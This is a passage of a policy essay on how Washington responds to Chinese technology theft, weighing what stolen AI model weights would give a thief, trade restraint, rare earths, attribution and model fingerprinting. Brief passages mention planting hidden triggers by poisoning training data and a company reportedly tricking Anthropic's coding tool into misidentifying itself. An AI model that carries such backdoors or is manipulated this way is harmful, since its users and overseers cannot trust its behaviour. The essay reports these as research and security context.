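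So diffuse harm can explain restraint over wind turbines and steel, but not over fighters. The fighter case was military espionage, which the United States also practises, and that may be enough to explain the mild response. Or officials may not have expected the stolen files to let China build an F-22.

### From a stolen design to a working product

The political scientist Jon Lindsay argued in *The Impact of China on Cybersecurity* (2014/15) that the volume of stolen data is a poor measure of what the thief gains. Someone has to find the useful files among many useless ones, translate and understand them, and pass them to a manufacturer that wants them. The manufacturer then has to fit them into its own production. A large bureaucracy can fail at any of these steps, and Lindsay thought China often did.

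In *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (2018/19), Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli argue that modern weapons are harder to copy than older ones because they are more complex. Before the First World War, Germany matched Britain's new battleships within a few years. China had much more trouble matching the F-22, even with the help of espionage, and its counterpart, the J-20, first entered service with Russian engines. A modern fighter depends on so many parts working together that much of the necessary knowledge is in the habits of experienced teams, not in drawings. A country also needs laboratories, suppliers and test facilities nearly as good as those of the country it is copying.

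The best reply comes from East Germany, whose intelligence service kept records of the industrial information its agents collected in the West. *Industrial Espionage and Productivity* (2020), by the economists Albrecht Glitz and Erik Meyersson, compared those records with productivity in different industries. It estimated that without the spying, the average productivity gap between West and East Germany would have been 6.3 percentage points wider by the end of the Cold War. Most of the benefit came from a fairly small number of high-quality pieces of information, and the benefit was largest in industries that were already close to the Western level.

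This suggests that the difficulty Lindsay and the Gillis described lessens as the thief becomes more skilled. China still had a lot to learn about jet engines in 2014, but in 2026 it has experienced AI laboratories that publish strong models of their own, and engineers who could probably make good use of whatever they stole. Know-how is also becoming easier to steal, because as companies hand more work to AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own), they write down procedures that used to exist only in their engineers' heads. Lohn warned that this puts more of a company's expertise into files a hacker can copy.

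A thief who stole weights would mostly avoid this difficulty, because the model is already finished. The thief would face the obstacles that Chinese engineers struggled with on the F-22 only when trying to build the next model.

### What a thief would need besides the weights

A stolen model's value depends a good deal on how many copies the thief can run. A few copies could look for flaws in software or advise a team of engineers. Doing the work of a large part of the economy would take an enormous number, and American chip controls limit how many China can run. The forecaster Peter Wildeford, cited in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), estimates that AI companies use roughly 10,000 times as much computing power on their own models as ordinary users do, which lets them achieve far more with the same model. A thief short of chips would fall somewhere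 between ordinary users and the AI companies.

Some uses need very little scale. On 5 December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had told the US government, and they withheld their methods and tightened security around their most capable models. They saw no immediate threat to the public. The weaknesses do not affect the newer "post-quantum" standards, which cryptographers designed to withstand future quantum computers.

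A thief who took one of those models might find the same weaknesses. Once someone has worked out such an attack, others can use it without the model, so the thief would not need a national network of data centres to benefit from it. The thief's time would be limited, because each system that moves to the newer standards is safe from the attack. Both companies plan to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027. Others will take longer, and a spy agency that has stored old encrypted messages might still be able to read them.

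This is probably the most concrete example so far of how a stolen model could matter to national security within months, but it is limited. The companies have not published enough for outsiders to judge how damaging an attack would be, and they pointed out that laboratories outside the United States are also doing research. If a Chinese laboratory can find the weaknesses with its own model, a theft would only help it find them sooner.

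China might also distrust a model it had stolen. Lohn cited research showing that as few as 250 documents in a model's training data can plant a hidden trigger, a phrase that makes the model misbehave. He also noted that leaked Anthropic code contained a routine for poisoning models built to copy the company's product. Chinese officials already worry about depending on foreign AI, and they might hesitate to let a stolen American model plan a military operation. They would have less reason to worry about using one to find software flaws, because engineers can check each flaw it finds.

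To build a successor, the thief would still need the owner's training methods, and Anthropic evidently guards its own closely. When the independent evaluator METR examined how fast the company was progressing, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic said it did this to protect information that "could accelerate other AI developers".

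Meanwhile the stolen model goes out of date. This is the main reason Alvin Graylin, a technology executive with 35 years' experience of China, doubts that any lead in AI can be decisive. In *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, he argues that AI has no finish line and that every software advantage is temporary. His best example is Mythos, the hacking model that Anthropic was withholding in the spring of 2026. Within weeks, he reports, new tests showed that OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which anyone could use, was about as good at cybersecurity. A spy agency that had gone to great trouble to steal Mythos would have gained little.

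### Would the weights speed up the thief's own research?

Graylin's argument is weaker if a stolen model can help build its own replacement. METR's assessment is the best public evidence on whether it can. A METR team spent 11 weeks, from August to October 2026, studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. The team estimated that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

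According to Lorica's summary in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. It tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to help from AI, and thought other causes had probably mattered more in late 2025. It found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the pace from rising further over the next year.

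The estimate is rough. The speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and it falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes models from other companies. Most of the tasks had clear right answers, unlike much of real research. But METR had also seen evidence which Anthropic would not let it publish, and Mowshowitz takes this to mean that the full case is stronger than the public one.

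A thief should not expect the same benefit as the company METR measured, which had plenty of chips, its own research methods and a staff used to working with these models. A Chinese laboratory would have fewer chips, and it would have to divide them between the stolen model and its own experiments. It may also already get part of the benefit from public American models. *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026) lists help from American models among the ways Chinese developers draw on the United States, along with distillation, smuggled chips and espionage. If a laboratory's engineers already use a public American model for programming, a stolen one helps them only to the extent that it is better.

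### How far behind is China?

A thief gains more from stolen weights the further behind it is. Estimates made in 2026 put China two to nine months behind the United States, so how much it would gain is uncertain.

CAISI (2026), the US government's centre for testing AI models, evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and found it about eight months behind the best publicly released American models. The same month, Lohn put Chinese models about half a year behind, and Kyle Chan, another witness before Congress, said "several months or more". In May, Graylin put the gap at only two to three months, down from 12 to 14. In September, the browser maker Mozilla put Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download, four months behind, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*.

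The most recent estimate is a forecast, and it is higher than the earlier ones. On 27 November, Ahmed (2026) wrote in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that the gap could reach nine months as chip controls and the crackdown on distillation take effect.

Part of the disagreement is over what to measure. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the gap at about 3 per cent, but that is a difference in performance, which is hard to convert into months. A model can score within a few points of the leader on a test that both find easy and still be far behind on harder work. CAISI's estimate of eight months is more persuasive than a comparison of popularity or price because it combines a set of tests, though it covers only one Chinese model at one point in the year. Six months is a reasonable middle figure.

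The published gap could still understate what a thief would gain. It comes mostly from comparing released models, while the leading companies keep stronger ones to themselves, and a thief inside a company's network would presumably take the best model available. The gap also reflects whatever help Chinese developers already get from American models. If distillation became much harder, they would probably fall further behind, and stolen weights would be worth more to them.

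### A worked example

A simple calculation shows how these things fit together. It rests on four assumptions:

- On the day of the theft, the thief's best model is as good as the owner's best model was six months earlier.
- Both sides normally improve at the same speed, so without the theft the gap would stay at six months.
- The thief copies the owner's newest model and needs two months to get it running on enough chips to be useful.
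- The owner goes on improving its models as before.

Suppose first that the copy does nothing for the thief's research. When the thief starts running it in month two, the owner has moved on by two months, so the thief is two months behind instead of six. The copy does not improve, so the gap grows by a month each month. By month six the gap is six months again, and the thief's own engineers would have built something as good by then anyway. The gain lasts four months and shrinks throughout.

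Now suppose the copy doubles the speed of the thief's research from month two to month six, so that the thief's engineers do eight months' work in four. After that the two sides improve at the same speed again, because by then the thief would have built an equally good assistant even without the theft. The thief's own model catches up with the copy in month four and overtakes it, and in month six the thief is two months behind the owner. The copy is obsolete by then, but the thief keeps the four months it gained for as long as the two sides improve at the same speed.

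| Months after the theft | Gap without a theft | Gap if the copy does not speed research | Gap if the copy doubles research speed until month 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 months | 6 months | 6 months |
| 2 | 6 months | 2 months | 2 months |
| 4 | 6 months | 4 months | 4 months |
| 6 | 6 months | 6 months | 2 months |
| 12 | 6 months | 6 months | 2 months |

The two versions look the same until month four, so before then an outside observer of the thief's best model could not tell whether the advantage was about to fade or become permanent.

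In the version without faster research, the gain lasts as long as the original gap minus the time needed to deploy the copy. If the gap is eight months, as CAISI puts it, the gain would last six months. With Graylin's figure of three months it would last one month, and with his lower figure of two the copy would be obsolete the day it started running. Each month added to deployment, for example by keeping chips scarce, therefore shortens the gain by a month.

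In the other version, the result depends almost entirely on how much the copy speeds up research. If the copy made research 1.4 times as fast instead of twice as fast, the thief would end up 4.4 months behind, a permanent gain of 1.6 months. At 1.1 times, it would end up 5.6 months behind, with almost no benefit. At 2.9 times, the top of METR's range, it would finish 1.6 months ahead of the company it stole from. A thief with too few chips is more likely to be near the bottom of the range than the top.

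The calculation leaves out what the thief could do in that time. Four months of better hacking could be enough to break into many networks and leave hidden access that would still be there after the model was out of date. A month's lead may also matter more than it used to. If American companies really are improving their models twice as fast as before, a six-month gap covers as much progress as a year did in 2024.

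### Judging the loss in time

If the US government judges a theft to be a decisive strategic loss, by definition it no longer sees the harm as spread out or bearable, so this reason for restraint no longer applies. The remaining questions are whether the government is right and whether it can reach that judgement in time to act.

Graylin gives good reasons to suspect that it would be wrong. AI companies and their investors promote the idea of a decisive lead, which helps them get lighter regulation and more government money. Armed forces are also slow to adopt new models. Approving a model for secret American military work can take more than a year, and the United States reportedly planned its 2026 operations against Iran with a model that was 20 months old. If an army uses models that old, a lead of a few months should not matter much on the battlefield. Graylin thinks Chinese agencies adopt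 models faster, though. Chan also described the Chinese government as more interested in spreading AI through factories and hospitals than in being first to build human-level AI.

These are strong reasons not to treat every stolen model as a catastrophe. They apply less well to hacking, codebreaking and AI research, where a government agency or laboratory could use a model without equipping an army with it. Graylin also wrote in the spring, before METR's assessment. Evidence since then makes it harder to assume that every lead will fade by itself, but it is not enough to show that a stolen model would give China a lasting lead.

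A theft is therefore most likely to be decisive if the model is well ahead of anything China could build or buy, China has enough chips to use it, and the model could either speed up Chinese research substantially or do lasting damage in a few months. American officials could learn some of this from the owner, which would know what its model could do. They would know much less about how many chips the thief had set aside for it or how much faster the thief's engineers were working.

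It is also hard to assess a model's risks quickly, even with the owner's help. Anthropic has an early-warning threshold for the risk that AI will automate AI research, and its August 2026 risk report covered the models it had on 15 July. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the danger of catastrophe from those models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. METR published the review on 5 November, nearly four months after 15 July, and could not reach a firmer conclusion even with extensive access to the company's private data.

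A government facing a theft would presumably work faster than that. If it took as long and noticed the theft on the first day, the copy in the worked example would have just over two months of useful life left when the government decided. If the copy was also speeding up research, the thief's engineers would already have been using it for nearly two months.

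## How far did economic ties with China hold Washington back?

In 2024 Americans bought about $440 billion of goods from China and sold about $144 billion there, so a penalty for technology theft big enough for Beijing to notice would probably hurt Americans too. Since at least 2011, U.S. officials have given this as a reason for holding back, though usually anonymously.

### What a penalty costs the country that imposes it

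When Washington restricts trade with China, American firms are often the first to lose money. After it restricted sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China in April 2025, Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge in a single quarter, mostly for inventory and orders it could no longer use. Companies facing such losses lobby against further restrictions. Caputo and Curi (2026), in *Scoop*, report that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, largely persuaded Trump and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick that selling China less powerful chips is good for American security. The argument is that such sales keep China dependent on the United States and give it less reason to develop its own chips.

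China can also retaliate against companies that had nothing to do with the penalty, even victims of theft. Other firms could see this in the case of Micron, whose memory-chip designs Fujian Jinhua allegedly used. In May 2023 Chinese regulators told operators of critical infrastructure to stop buying Micron's products. The regulators cited cybersecurity, but many people outside China saw the order as retaliation for American chip controls. Micron said about half of its sales to companies based in China were at risk.

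A penalty may also disrupt negotiations on other issues. After Trump and Xi met in Washington in September 2026, the two governments proposed $60 billion of reciprocal tariff cuts on goods including American farm products. They had not finalised the plan by early November, according to gCaptain's *China Extends US Trade Truce by Two Months* (2026), a Reuters report. Any new penalty in those weeks would have put the plan at risk.

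China can be hurt in the same ways, so trade doesn't automatically protect the thief. Lawfare's *Disconcerting U.S. Cyber Deterrence Troubles Continue* argued in September 2015 that Washington still could not punish hackers without hurting American interests more than theirs. Within days, Xi had made his pledge on commercial hacking to avoid sanctions, so Chinese officials evidently thought they had plenty to lose too. The effect of trade depends on which side expects to be hurt more, and that depends more on what the two countries trade than on how much.

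### Rare earths

Rare earths are 17 metals, several of which manufacturers use to make very strong magnets for car motors, missiles and fighter aircraft. The US Geological Survey put American imports of rare-earth compounds and metals in 2024 at about $170 million from all countries, less than a two-thousandth of what Americans spent on Chinese goods. But China refines roughly nine-tenths of the world's supply and makes about the same share of the magnets. If China stops selling shoes, an American importer can buy them from Vietnam within months, but nobody can build a refinery and train its staff that fast.

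Because the trade is small, Chinese exporters also lose little money when Beijing interrupts it, while a foreign car factory may have to stop for lack of a part that costs a few dollars. But customers look for other suppliers afterwards. When China held back rare earths from Japan in 2010 during a dispute over a fishing boat, Japan invested in an Australian producer, though it took most of a decade to cut China's share of its supply from about 90 per cent to about 60.

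In April 2025 China used this power against the United States. Two days after Trump announced new tariffs on almost every country, Beijing began requiring export licences for seven rare earths and the magnets that contain them. Ford closed its Chicago plant for a week in May because it ran out of magnets. Washington replied by restricting exports of chip-design software and jet-engine parts, and by July both sides had eased their controls.

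Economic ties held Washington back again that autumn, when China used restrictions on minerals to win the suspension of an American export control. On 29 September the Commerce Department extended the Entity List to companies at least half owned by listed firms, to stop those firms from buying through subsidiaries. On 9 October China announced much wider controls, under which even foreign-made goods containing small amounts of Chinese rare earths would need a licence. Chinese officials would also decide case by case whether to allow exports of rare earths for making advanced chips. At the end of October Trump and Xi agreed a truce, and each side suspended its new rules for a year.

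In the first trade war, China answered the 2018 tariffs mostly with tariffs of its own and by buying fewer soybeans. Washington set aside $28 billion to compensate farmers and kept most of the tariffs for years. When China withheld rare earths in 2025, Washington made concessions within months. The comparison is imperfect because the 2025 tariffs were far higher, reaching 145 per cent at one point, and American financial markets had fallen sharply. Still, it suggests that Washington can tolerate losing a large volume of trade more easily than losing a few inputs it can't replace.

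China has kept this pressure on. On 9 November 2026, Beijing announced that it would extend its pause on rare earth export curbs, but only until 10 January 2027 (Fitzgerald, 2026, *China extends pause on rare earth export curbs for two months*). The United States therefore has to stay on reasonable terms with China to get the next extension.

Washington is trying to become less dependent on China. In July 2025 the Pentagon agreed to buy a stake in MP Materials, which runs the main American rare-earth mine, and to support a large new magnet factory due to open in 2028. In June 2026 China imposed an export ban on ten American organisations, including MP Materials and another company, USA Rare Earth, according to *China adds 10 US entities to export control list* (2026) in Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper. The newspaper presents the ban as a reply to an American list of companies with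 military links. The ban could hinder two of the firms that are trying to replace Chinese supplies.

### When officials gave trade as the reason

In August 2011 the White House asked a group of officials from the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies, law enforcement and other departments for ways to deter Chinese hacking. Over three months they drew up options that included diplomacy, legal action, economic sanctions and covert attacks on computer networks. According to the Free Beacon's *Soft on Cyber Crime*, senior officials rejected the tougher options because they feared disrupting relations with China, a major trading partner that held $1.2 trillion of American government debt.

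Free Beacon, a conservative news site, published this account in early 2013 and relied on unnamed officials, some of whom plainly disliked the policy. The White House would not discuss its internal deliberations. Even if the account is accurate, trade was probably only part of the reason. The administration also wanted China's help with the Iranian and North Korean nuclear programmes. Free Beacon called sanctions on China's military largely symbolic, so officials may also have thought they would gain little from them.

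The worry about debt looks weak in hindsight, because selling American bonds quickly would have lowered their price while China still held most of them. In 2012 the Pentagon told Congress that using the debt as a threat would probably hurt China more than the United States. So officials in 2011 seem to have been worrying partly about the less dangerous kind of dependence.

In December 2025, the administration also paused a plan to sanction China over break-ins at American telephone networks because officials worried about the October truce. Axios' *How China is shackling Trump's cyber agenda* reports this, citing the *Financial Times*. An American official responded that the administration wanted good trade relations without giving up national security, and listed China's commitments, including to "keep rare earths flowing". Matt Pearl of the Center for Strategic and International Studies,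 a Washington research institute, told Axios that earlier administrations had also gone easier on China during economic talks.

This case fits the explanation closely because officials had a plan and dropped it for the sake of a particular deal. But the hackers were spying on communications rather than stealing technology, so the case is only indirect evidence of how Washington would respond to technology theft.

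The decision on DeepSeek is more directly relevant. In 2025 a committee of several departments approved adding DeepSeek, the memory-chip maker CXMT and more than 100 other companies to the Entity List. Stan points out that this approval normally comes just before a listing, and that a senior State Department official had already accused DeepSeek of supporting China's military and intelligence operations. The responsible officials had concluded that the companies were a security risk. In June 2026 Reuters reported that the administration had held back the listings to avoid raising tensions with Beijing.

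In Global Times' *US reportedly moves to hold off blacklisting DeepSeek* (2026), Hu Qimu, a professor in China, called the delay "a positive signal" as relations were becoming steadier. Hu also argued that export controls do little except push Chinese companies to develop their own technology. If so, the United States lost little by waiting, but Beijing's strong objections to the controls suggest that it doesn't think they help Chinese companies.

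Washington was still listing some Chinese companies. Less than two weeks before the Reuters report, the Pentagon had added Alibaba, Baidu and the carmakers BYD and NIO to its own list of companies with links to China's military. That list is milder than the Entity List because it mainly affects defence contracts and reputations. Trade ties may have led Washington to choose the milder list, but that list still provoked China's export ban on the ten American organisations.

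By late November 2026 the Commerce Department still appeared not to have listed DeepSeek or CXMT.

### Did trade ties stop Washington or slow it down?

Trade ties did not stop the United States from imposing tariffs on China in 2018. Mary Amiti, Stephen Redding and David Weinstein found in *The Impact of the 2018 Tariffs on Prices and Welfare* (2019) that American buyers paid almost the whole cost. By December 2018, that year's tariffs, including those on other countries' goods, were costing buyers an extra $3 billion a month in tax and the economy another $1.4 billion a month in lost efficiency. The chip controls also had an economic cost, but Washington kept them even after China retaliated. When Washington tightened the controls in December 2024, China responded the next day by banning exports to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, three minerals with military and electronic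 uses.

The measures that officials put off had different fates:

| Measure | When officials held back | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Legal action against China's government and military | 2011 | The Justice Department charged five officers in May 2014 |
| Sanctions for commercial hacking | 2011 and September 2015 | The Treasury had the power from April 2015 but had not used it against China for this purpose by late 2018 |
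| Covert network attacks | 2011 | No public evidence of any in reply to technology theft |
| Entity List additions for DeepSeek, CXMT and more than 100 others | From 2025 | Apparently still on hold in late November 2026 |
| Entity List addition for Megaspeed | May to November 2026 | The Commerce Department announced it on 23 November 2026 |

Megaspeed, in the last row, is a Singapore company that American investigators suspect of smuggling Nvidia chips into China. It denies wrongdoing. The case involves smuggling rather than theft, but the reporting on how officials argued about it is unusually detailed. Caputo and Curi spoke to six people who had heard the discussions or been briefed on them. Trump approved action against suspected chip smuggling in May, in August and on 5 November, but none was taken. In the November meeting Lutnick warned that the measures "will start a trade war with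 China". The others answered that China was already doing what Lutnick feared. The Commerce Department denied that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had confronted Lutnick, and did not immediately comment on the rest.

Bessent blamed Lutnick in public. *Scott Bessent says Treasury wanted to blacklist Megaspeed 'for months'* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports his claim that the Treasury, Defense and State departments had all wanted the listing but that only Commerce could make it. Bessent had led the trade talks with China and knew the risks as well as anyone. So trade with China did not dictate one answer. Senior officials who knew the same facts disagreed about the likely damage, and the most worried of them, Lutnick, ran Commerce, which had to approve the listing.

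Trump has given the same reason, saying that if Washington acted, "you could have a blow-up with China", according to The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump aides Bessent, Lutnick clash over chip exports*. This is better evidence than most of the record because Trump makes the final decision and said it in public. It doesn't rule out other motives, such as protecting Nvidia's sales. Lutnick has agreed to answer questions at a Senate hearing on 17 December, and senators voted to compel the testimony in case he changes course, according to The Independent's *Trump Puts Lutnick onstage as China Chip Controversy Shadows TSMC Groundbreaking* (2026).

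The Commerce Department added Megaspeed to its trade blacklist about six months after Trump first approved action (Revell, 2026, *Trump admin adds Megaspeed to Commerce Department trade blacklist after Nvidia scandal*). The listing followed a scandal over a former Megaspeed executive whom American officials suspect of working for Chinese intelligence. By then the delay had become a political embarrassment, and trade with China was no less important than before.

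The rule on remote access to chips came out eight days before the listing, just after China had extended the truce and shortly before Trump was due to meet Xi at a summit in China. In 2015 Washington had put off sanctions partly because Xi was about to visit, so trade ties held it back less this time. The Commerce Department said that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed the writing of the rule, which suggests that other departments had lost patience.

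A wish not to provoke Beijing may still have influenced both measures. The rule applies to data centres outside China, and Megaspeed and the six other organisations listed with it are in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand. *US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis* (2026) adds that the listing left out a footnote that usually extends such bans to foreign-made goods containing American technology. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, doubted that the listing would stop Megaspeed from buying AI chips. The Commerce Department said that existing rules already covered them.

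Members of Congress want to limit this kind of delay. In June 2026 Senators Marsha Blackburn and Mark Kelly introduced a bill to speed up Entity List decisions (Ripon Advance, *Blackburn proposes legislation to expedite changes to nation's Entity List*, 2026). In November Senator Pete Ricketts proposed giving the Commerce Department 30 days to decide on Megaspeed. Deadlines like these would make it harder for one department to put off a decision indefinitely, though they would not change what a penalty costs.

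The evidence therefore suggests that economic ties mostly led Washington to delay its responses and choose milder ones. It put off sanctions for commercial hacking for so long, though, that the delay amounted to a refusal. Trade ties explain the timing of decisions better than they explain why Washington never seems to have used sabotage, since a government willing to fight a trade war was not avoiding sabotage simply to protect trade.

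### If China stole a model's weights

If Washington judged a theft to be a decisive strategic loss, ordinary trade would probably restrain it much less. The $144 billion of goods that Americans sold to China in 2024 equalled about a sixth of US defence spending. A president who believed the balance of power was at stake could reasonably accept losing much of that trade, at least for a time. In 2015 Lawfare predicted that the thefts would continue until the losses were bad enough for retaliation to make sense, and a decisive loss would by definition be that bad.

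AI companies have few Chinese sales to protect, so the opposition would come mainly from others, such as chip designers, farmers and manufacturers with Chinese suppliers. These groups would still lobby, but they would find it harder to persuade a president to protect trade while intelligence officials were describing a threat to national security.

China's hold on rare earths would still be a problem. If Beijing cut off supplies, some factories would run short within weeks, and the new magnet plant is not due to open until 2028. The United States would also need magnets more if the dispute became military. A single F-35 fighter contains about 400 kilograms of rare-earth materials, according to an often-quoted Pentagon figure. A government preparing for a possible conflict would not want to lose a supplier of parts for its missiles and aircraft, even if it no longer cared about lost sales.

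China's ability to restrict rare earths would make tough economic measures harder for Washington to take, but would not rule them out. The most useful measure would be to cut the thief off from as many chips as possible, including those that Chinese companies rent abroad. China has already responded to chip controls by restricting minerals. The United States could threaten to withhold chip-design software and jet-engine parts, as it did in 2025, and stockpiles would give it some time.

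Delay would also matter more than in the earlier cases. If Washington took as long to respond to stolen weights as it did with Megaspeed, the response would come after about six months, when the copy in the worked example is already obsolete. It could still punish the theft, but too late to stop the thief from benefiting.

Covert sabotage would avoid many of these problems. If American hackers corrupted the stolen files, no American firm would lose a customer and no trade negotiator would have to defend a public announcement. The president could order it without the Commerce Department's approval. Pearl told Axios that indictments and offensive cyber operations were still available while the sanctions were on hold. Trade ties could make sabotage more attractive, because they discourage the public measures that a president would otherwise try first.

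That holds only as long as the operation stays secret. In 2011, officials reportedly rejected both sanctions and covert network attacks because either could damage relations with China. If Beijing discovered the sabotage, it could retaliate through trade rather than hacking, by letting the rare-earth waivers expire. American factories would then have to look for magnets elsewhere.

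## Was it ever too uncertain who was responsible?

Hackers hide where they are and can leave false clues, so Washington may have held back because it did not know whom to punish. That doubt covers four separate questions:

- Did a theft happen at all?
- Which people or group carried it out?
- Did the Chinese state direct them?
- Can the government show its proof in public?

A government can be almost certain of one answer and have little idea about the next.

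### How investigators trace a break-in

Rid and Buchanan (2014), in *Attributing Cyber Attacks*, describe an investigation on three levels. Technical staff work out how the intruders got in, using logs and any code left behind. Analysts then combine those clues with other information and test competing explanations of who had the skill and the motive. Finally, senior officials decide who was responsible and why. The conclusions usually become less certain from one level to the next, because a log can show which server sent a command, but code rarely reveals who wanted the operation.

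Investigators identify hackers from clues that include reused software, language settings, and the hackers' mistakes and working hours. The Chinese officers whom the Justice Department charged in 2014 had set their equipment to check for instructions only during Shanghai business hours, with a break for lunch. Most of these clues are easy to fake, so investigators look for many that point to the same culprit.

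Governments can also use intercepted calls, informants and satellite pictures to identify hackers. After intruders took data from the Pentagon, NASA and several universities in 1998, American investigators even checked old overhead images of suspect buildings for new communications equipment. They eventually attributed the break-ins to the Russian government with reasonable certainty, based mostly on evidence from outside the hacked computers.

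The best-known public case against China came from Mandiant, a private American security firm. Its report *APT1* (2013) describes a group that had broken into 141 organisations in 20 industries since 2006. Mandiant had investigated many of the break-ins, so it had little doubt that thefts had happened. To find out who was responsible, it watched the hackers log in to their own servers 1,905 times over two years. In 97 per cent of those sessions the keyboard was set to simplified Chinese, and nearly all the internet addresses were in China, most traceable to four networks in Shanghai.

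Mandiant then linked the group to Unit 61398 of the Chinese army. The unit had a 12-storey building in the same part of Shanghai, trained its staff in English and network operations, and had special fibre-optic lines that China Telecom supplied in the name of national defence. In 2010 Mandiant had written that there was "no way to determine" how far the Chinese government was involved, but three years later it concluded that the hackers were Unit 61398. The only alternative it saw was a secret, well-funded organisation of Chinese speakers doing the same work just outside the unit's gates.

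China's defence ministry replied that internet addresses prove nothing, because hackers routinely hijack other people's. That is a fair objection to relying on addresses alone, but anyone framing Unit 61398 would also have had to fake the language settings and the Shanghai connections for years, across more than a hundred victims.

The evidence was weaker on who gave the orders. Mandiant reasoned that the army answers to the Communist Party's leaders, so a campaign this large must have had their approval. That is likely, but Mandiant did not publish an order showing it. Goldsmith and Williams believed some officers had been hacking on the side for private clients, so the unit's involvement in a theft did not always mean Beijing had asked for it.

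### What officials knew and what they could prove

American officials often knew more than they published. Egloff argues in *Publicly attributing cyber attacks* that states have become better at attribution and have traced much of the significant activity. He treats the choice to accuse someone publicly as a separate decision. For example, Rid and Buchanan note that the 2014 indictment contained less forensic evidence than Mandiant had published about the same unit 15 months earlier.

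Evidence is withheld because the hackers read it too. After Mandiant published its report, the group went quiet for 41 days and stayed less active than usual until nearly 160 days after publication. Mandiant had expected the hackers to change their methods and become harder to follow. In 2015, the *Washington Post* reported that the Obama administration had decided not to formally blame China for the theft of federal personnel records, partly because it did not want to reveal its evidence.

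State direction has been harder to establish, and the government's wording reflects that. In August 2025 CISA and its partners described hackers who had broken into networks around the world as "state-sponsored". A year later NSA (2026) called another group, QTFY, only "China-linked". The September 2026 advisory on distillation used the weakest wording, "likely with Chinese government awareness". Under international law, a state is generally responsible for what private companies do if it instructs, directs or controls them, but knowing what they are doing is usually not enough.

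Yet the same advisory was confident about who had done the distilling. NSA, CISA and FBI listed the American models each company had used and described how MiniMax tried to trick Anthropic's programming tool into treating itself as a MiniMax product.

The public evidence was less consistent. The advisory lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025, but their makers did not release them until August and September 2025. This may just be careless editing, but such mistakes make it easier for Beijing to dismiss an accusation.

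Doubt about who was responsible doesn't explain why US officials stopped at indictments after 2013. If doubt had been the main restraint, they should have responded much more strongly when they were sure. Su Bin pleaded guilty over the stolen fighter data, and a jury convicted the intelligence officer Xu Yanjun over the jet-engine secrets, but the response in both cases was still a prison sentence. Before 2013, doubt may well have held officials back from public accusations, and better attribution probably did make the 2014 indictment possible.

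Uncertainty about who was responsible does help to explain whom U.S. officials punished. They can charge an engineer or put a company on the Entity List without showing that Beijing gave the order. Prosecutors did try to link the Google engineer Linwei Ding to the Chinese state, but a judge dismissed the counts that alleged that link.

Confident officials can also be wrong. In February 1998, while the United States was preparing for possible air strikes on Iraq, hackers broke into Pentagon networks and some officials suspected Baghdad. The hackers turned out to be two teenagers in California and a young Israeli. Mueller, a scholar of internet governance, has warned that public attributions usually rest on limited evidence and the reputation of whoever makes them. The record is evidence of how sure officials were, but outsiders can't check how often they were right.

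### Would anyone know that a model was missing?

If model weights were stolen, it could be difficult even to tell that a theft had happened. The owner's model would keep working as before, so the only sign may be an unusual transfer in a network log. The large size of frontier weights may not be enough protection, because a patient thief might move them out over months. Mandiant saw the Shanghai group take 6.5 terabytes of compressed data from one organisation over ten months, and the group kept its access to victims' networks for an average of 356 days.

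The theft of a model is easy to detect if the thief publishes it. In January 2024 an anonymous user posted a model called miqu-1-70b online, and Mistral soon confirmed that it came from a model the company had shared privately with early customers. A Chinese intelligence agency would have no reason to publish a stolen model and could run it on its own machines, where no American company could examine it.

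A sudden improvement in Chinese AI would be poor evidence of theft, though it might make American officials suspect one. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that chips and data centres, which are fairly easy to observe, can be misleading signs of progress because better algorithms also matter. Its example is DeepSeek's R1, which surprised senior officials of both the Biden and Trump administrations in January 2025. An anxious government could have mistaken such a jump for the result of stolen weights.

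Distillation makes such a mistake more likely, because a distilled model can resemble its source without containing any of its weights. For example, DeepSeek's V3 sometimes identified itself as ChatGPT, which suggests that its training data included ChatGPT's answers but isn't evidence that anyone stole weights. Just Security adds that outsiders can't easily measure how much a model gained from distillation, so they can't subtract that gain and treat the rest as evidence of something worse.

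### Fingerprinting a model

Researchers are working on better evidence through a method called model fingerprinting. A fingerprint is a feature of a model that survives modification and that unrelated models are unlikely to share. Some fingerprints, unlike watermarks, don't have to be added in advance. *SELF* (2025) points out that an owner who took no precautions could still look for these fingerprints after a theft.

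Some methods compare the weights themselves. In *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs*, Yoon, Chun and colleagues (2025) measured how widely the weights vary in certain parts of each layer of a model, which gives a profile from the first layer to the last. Two profiles with the same shape have a correlation of 1. As a simple check, they compared one of Meta's models with Nvidia's adaptation of it and found that the profile had hardly changed. Most pairs among the twelve models in the main comparison had correlations between 0.3 and 0.7. Huawei's Pangu Pro MoE and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B had a correlation of 0.927, and Yoon and colleagues concluded that Huawei had built its model from Alibaba's.

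Huawei denied this and said it had trained the model itself. The result is suggestive, but pairs within Alibaba's own family of models scored up to 0.9, so 0.927 is less striking than it first seems. Twelve models is also a small sample for judging which scores could be coincidence.

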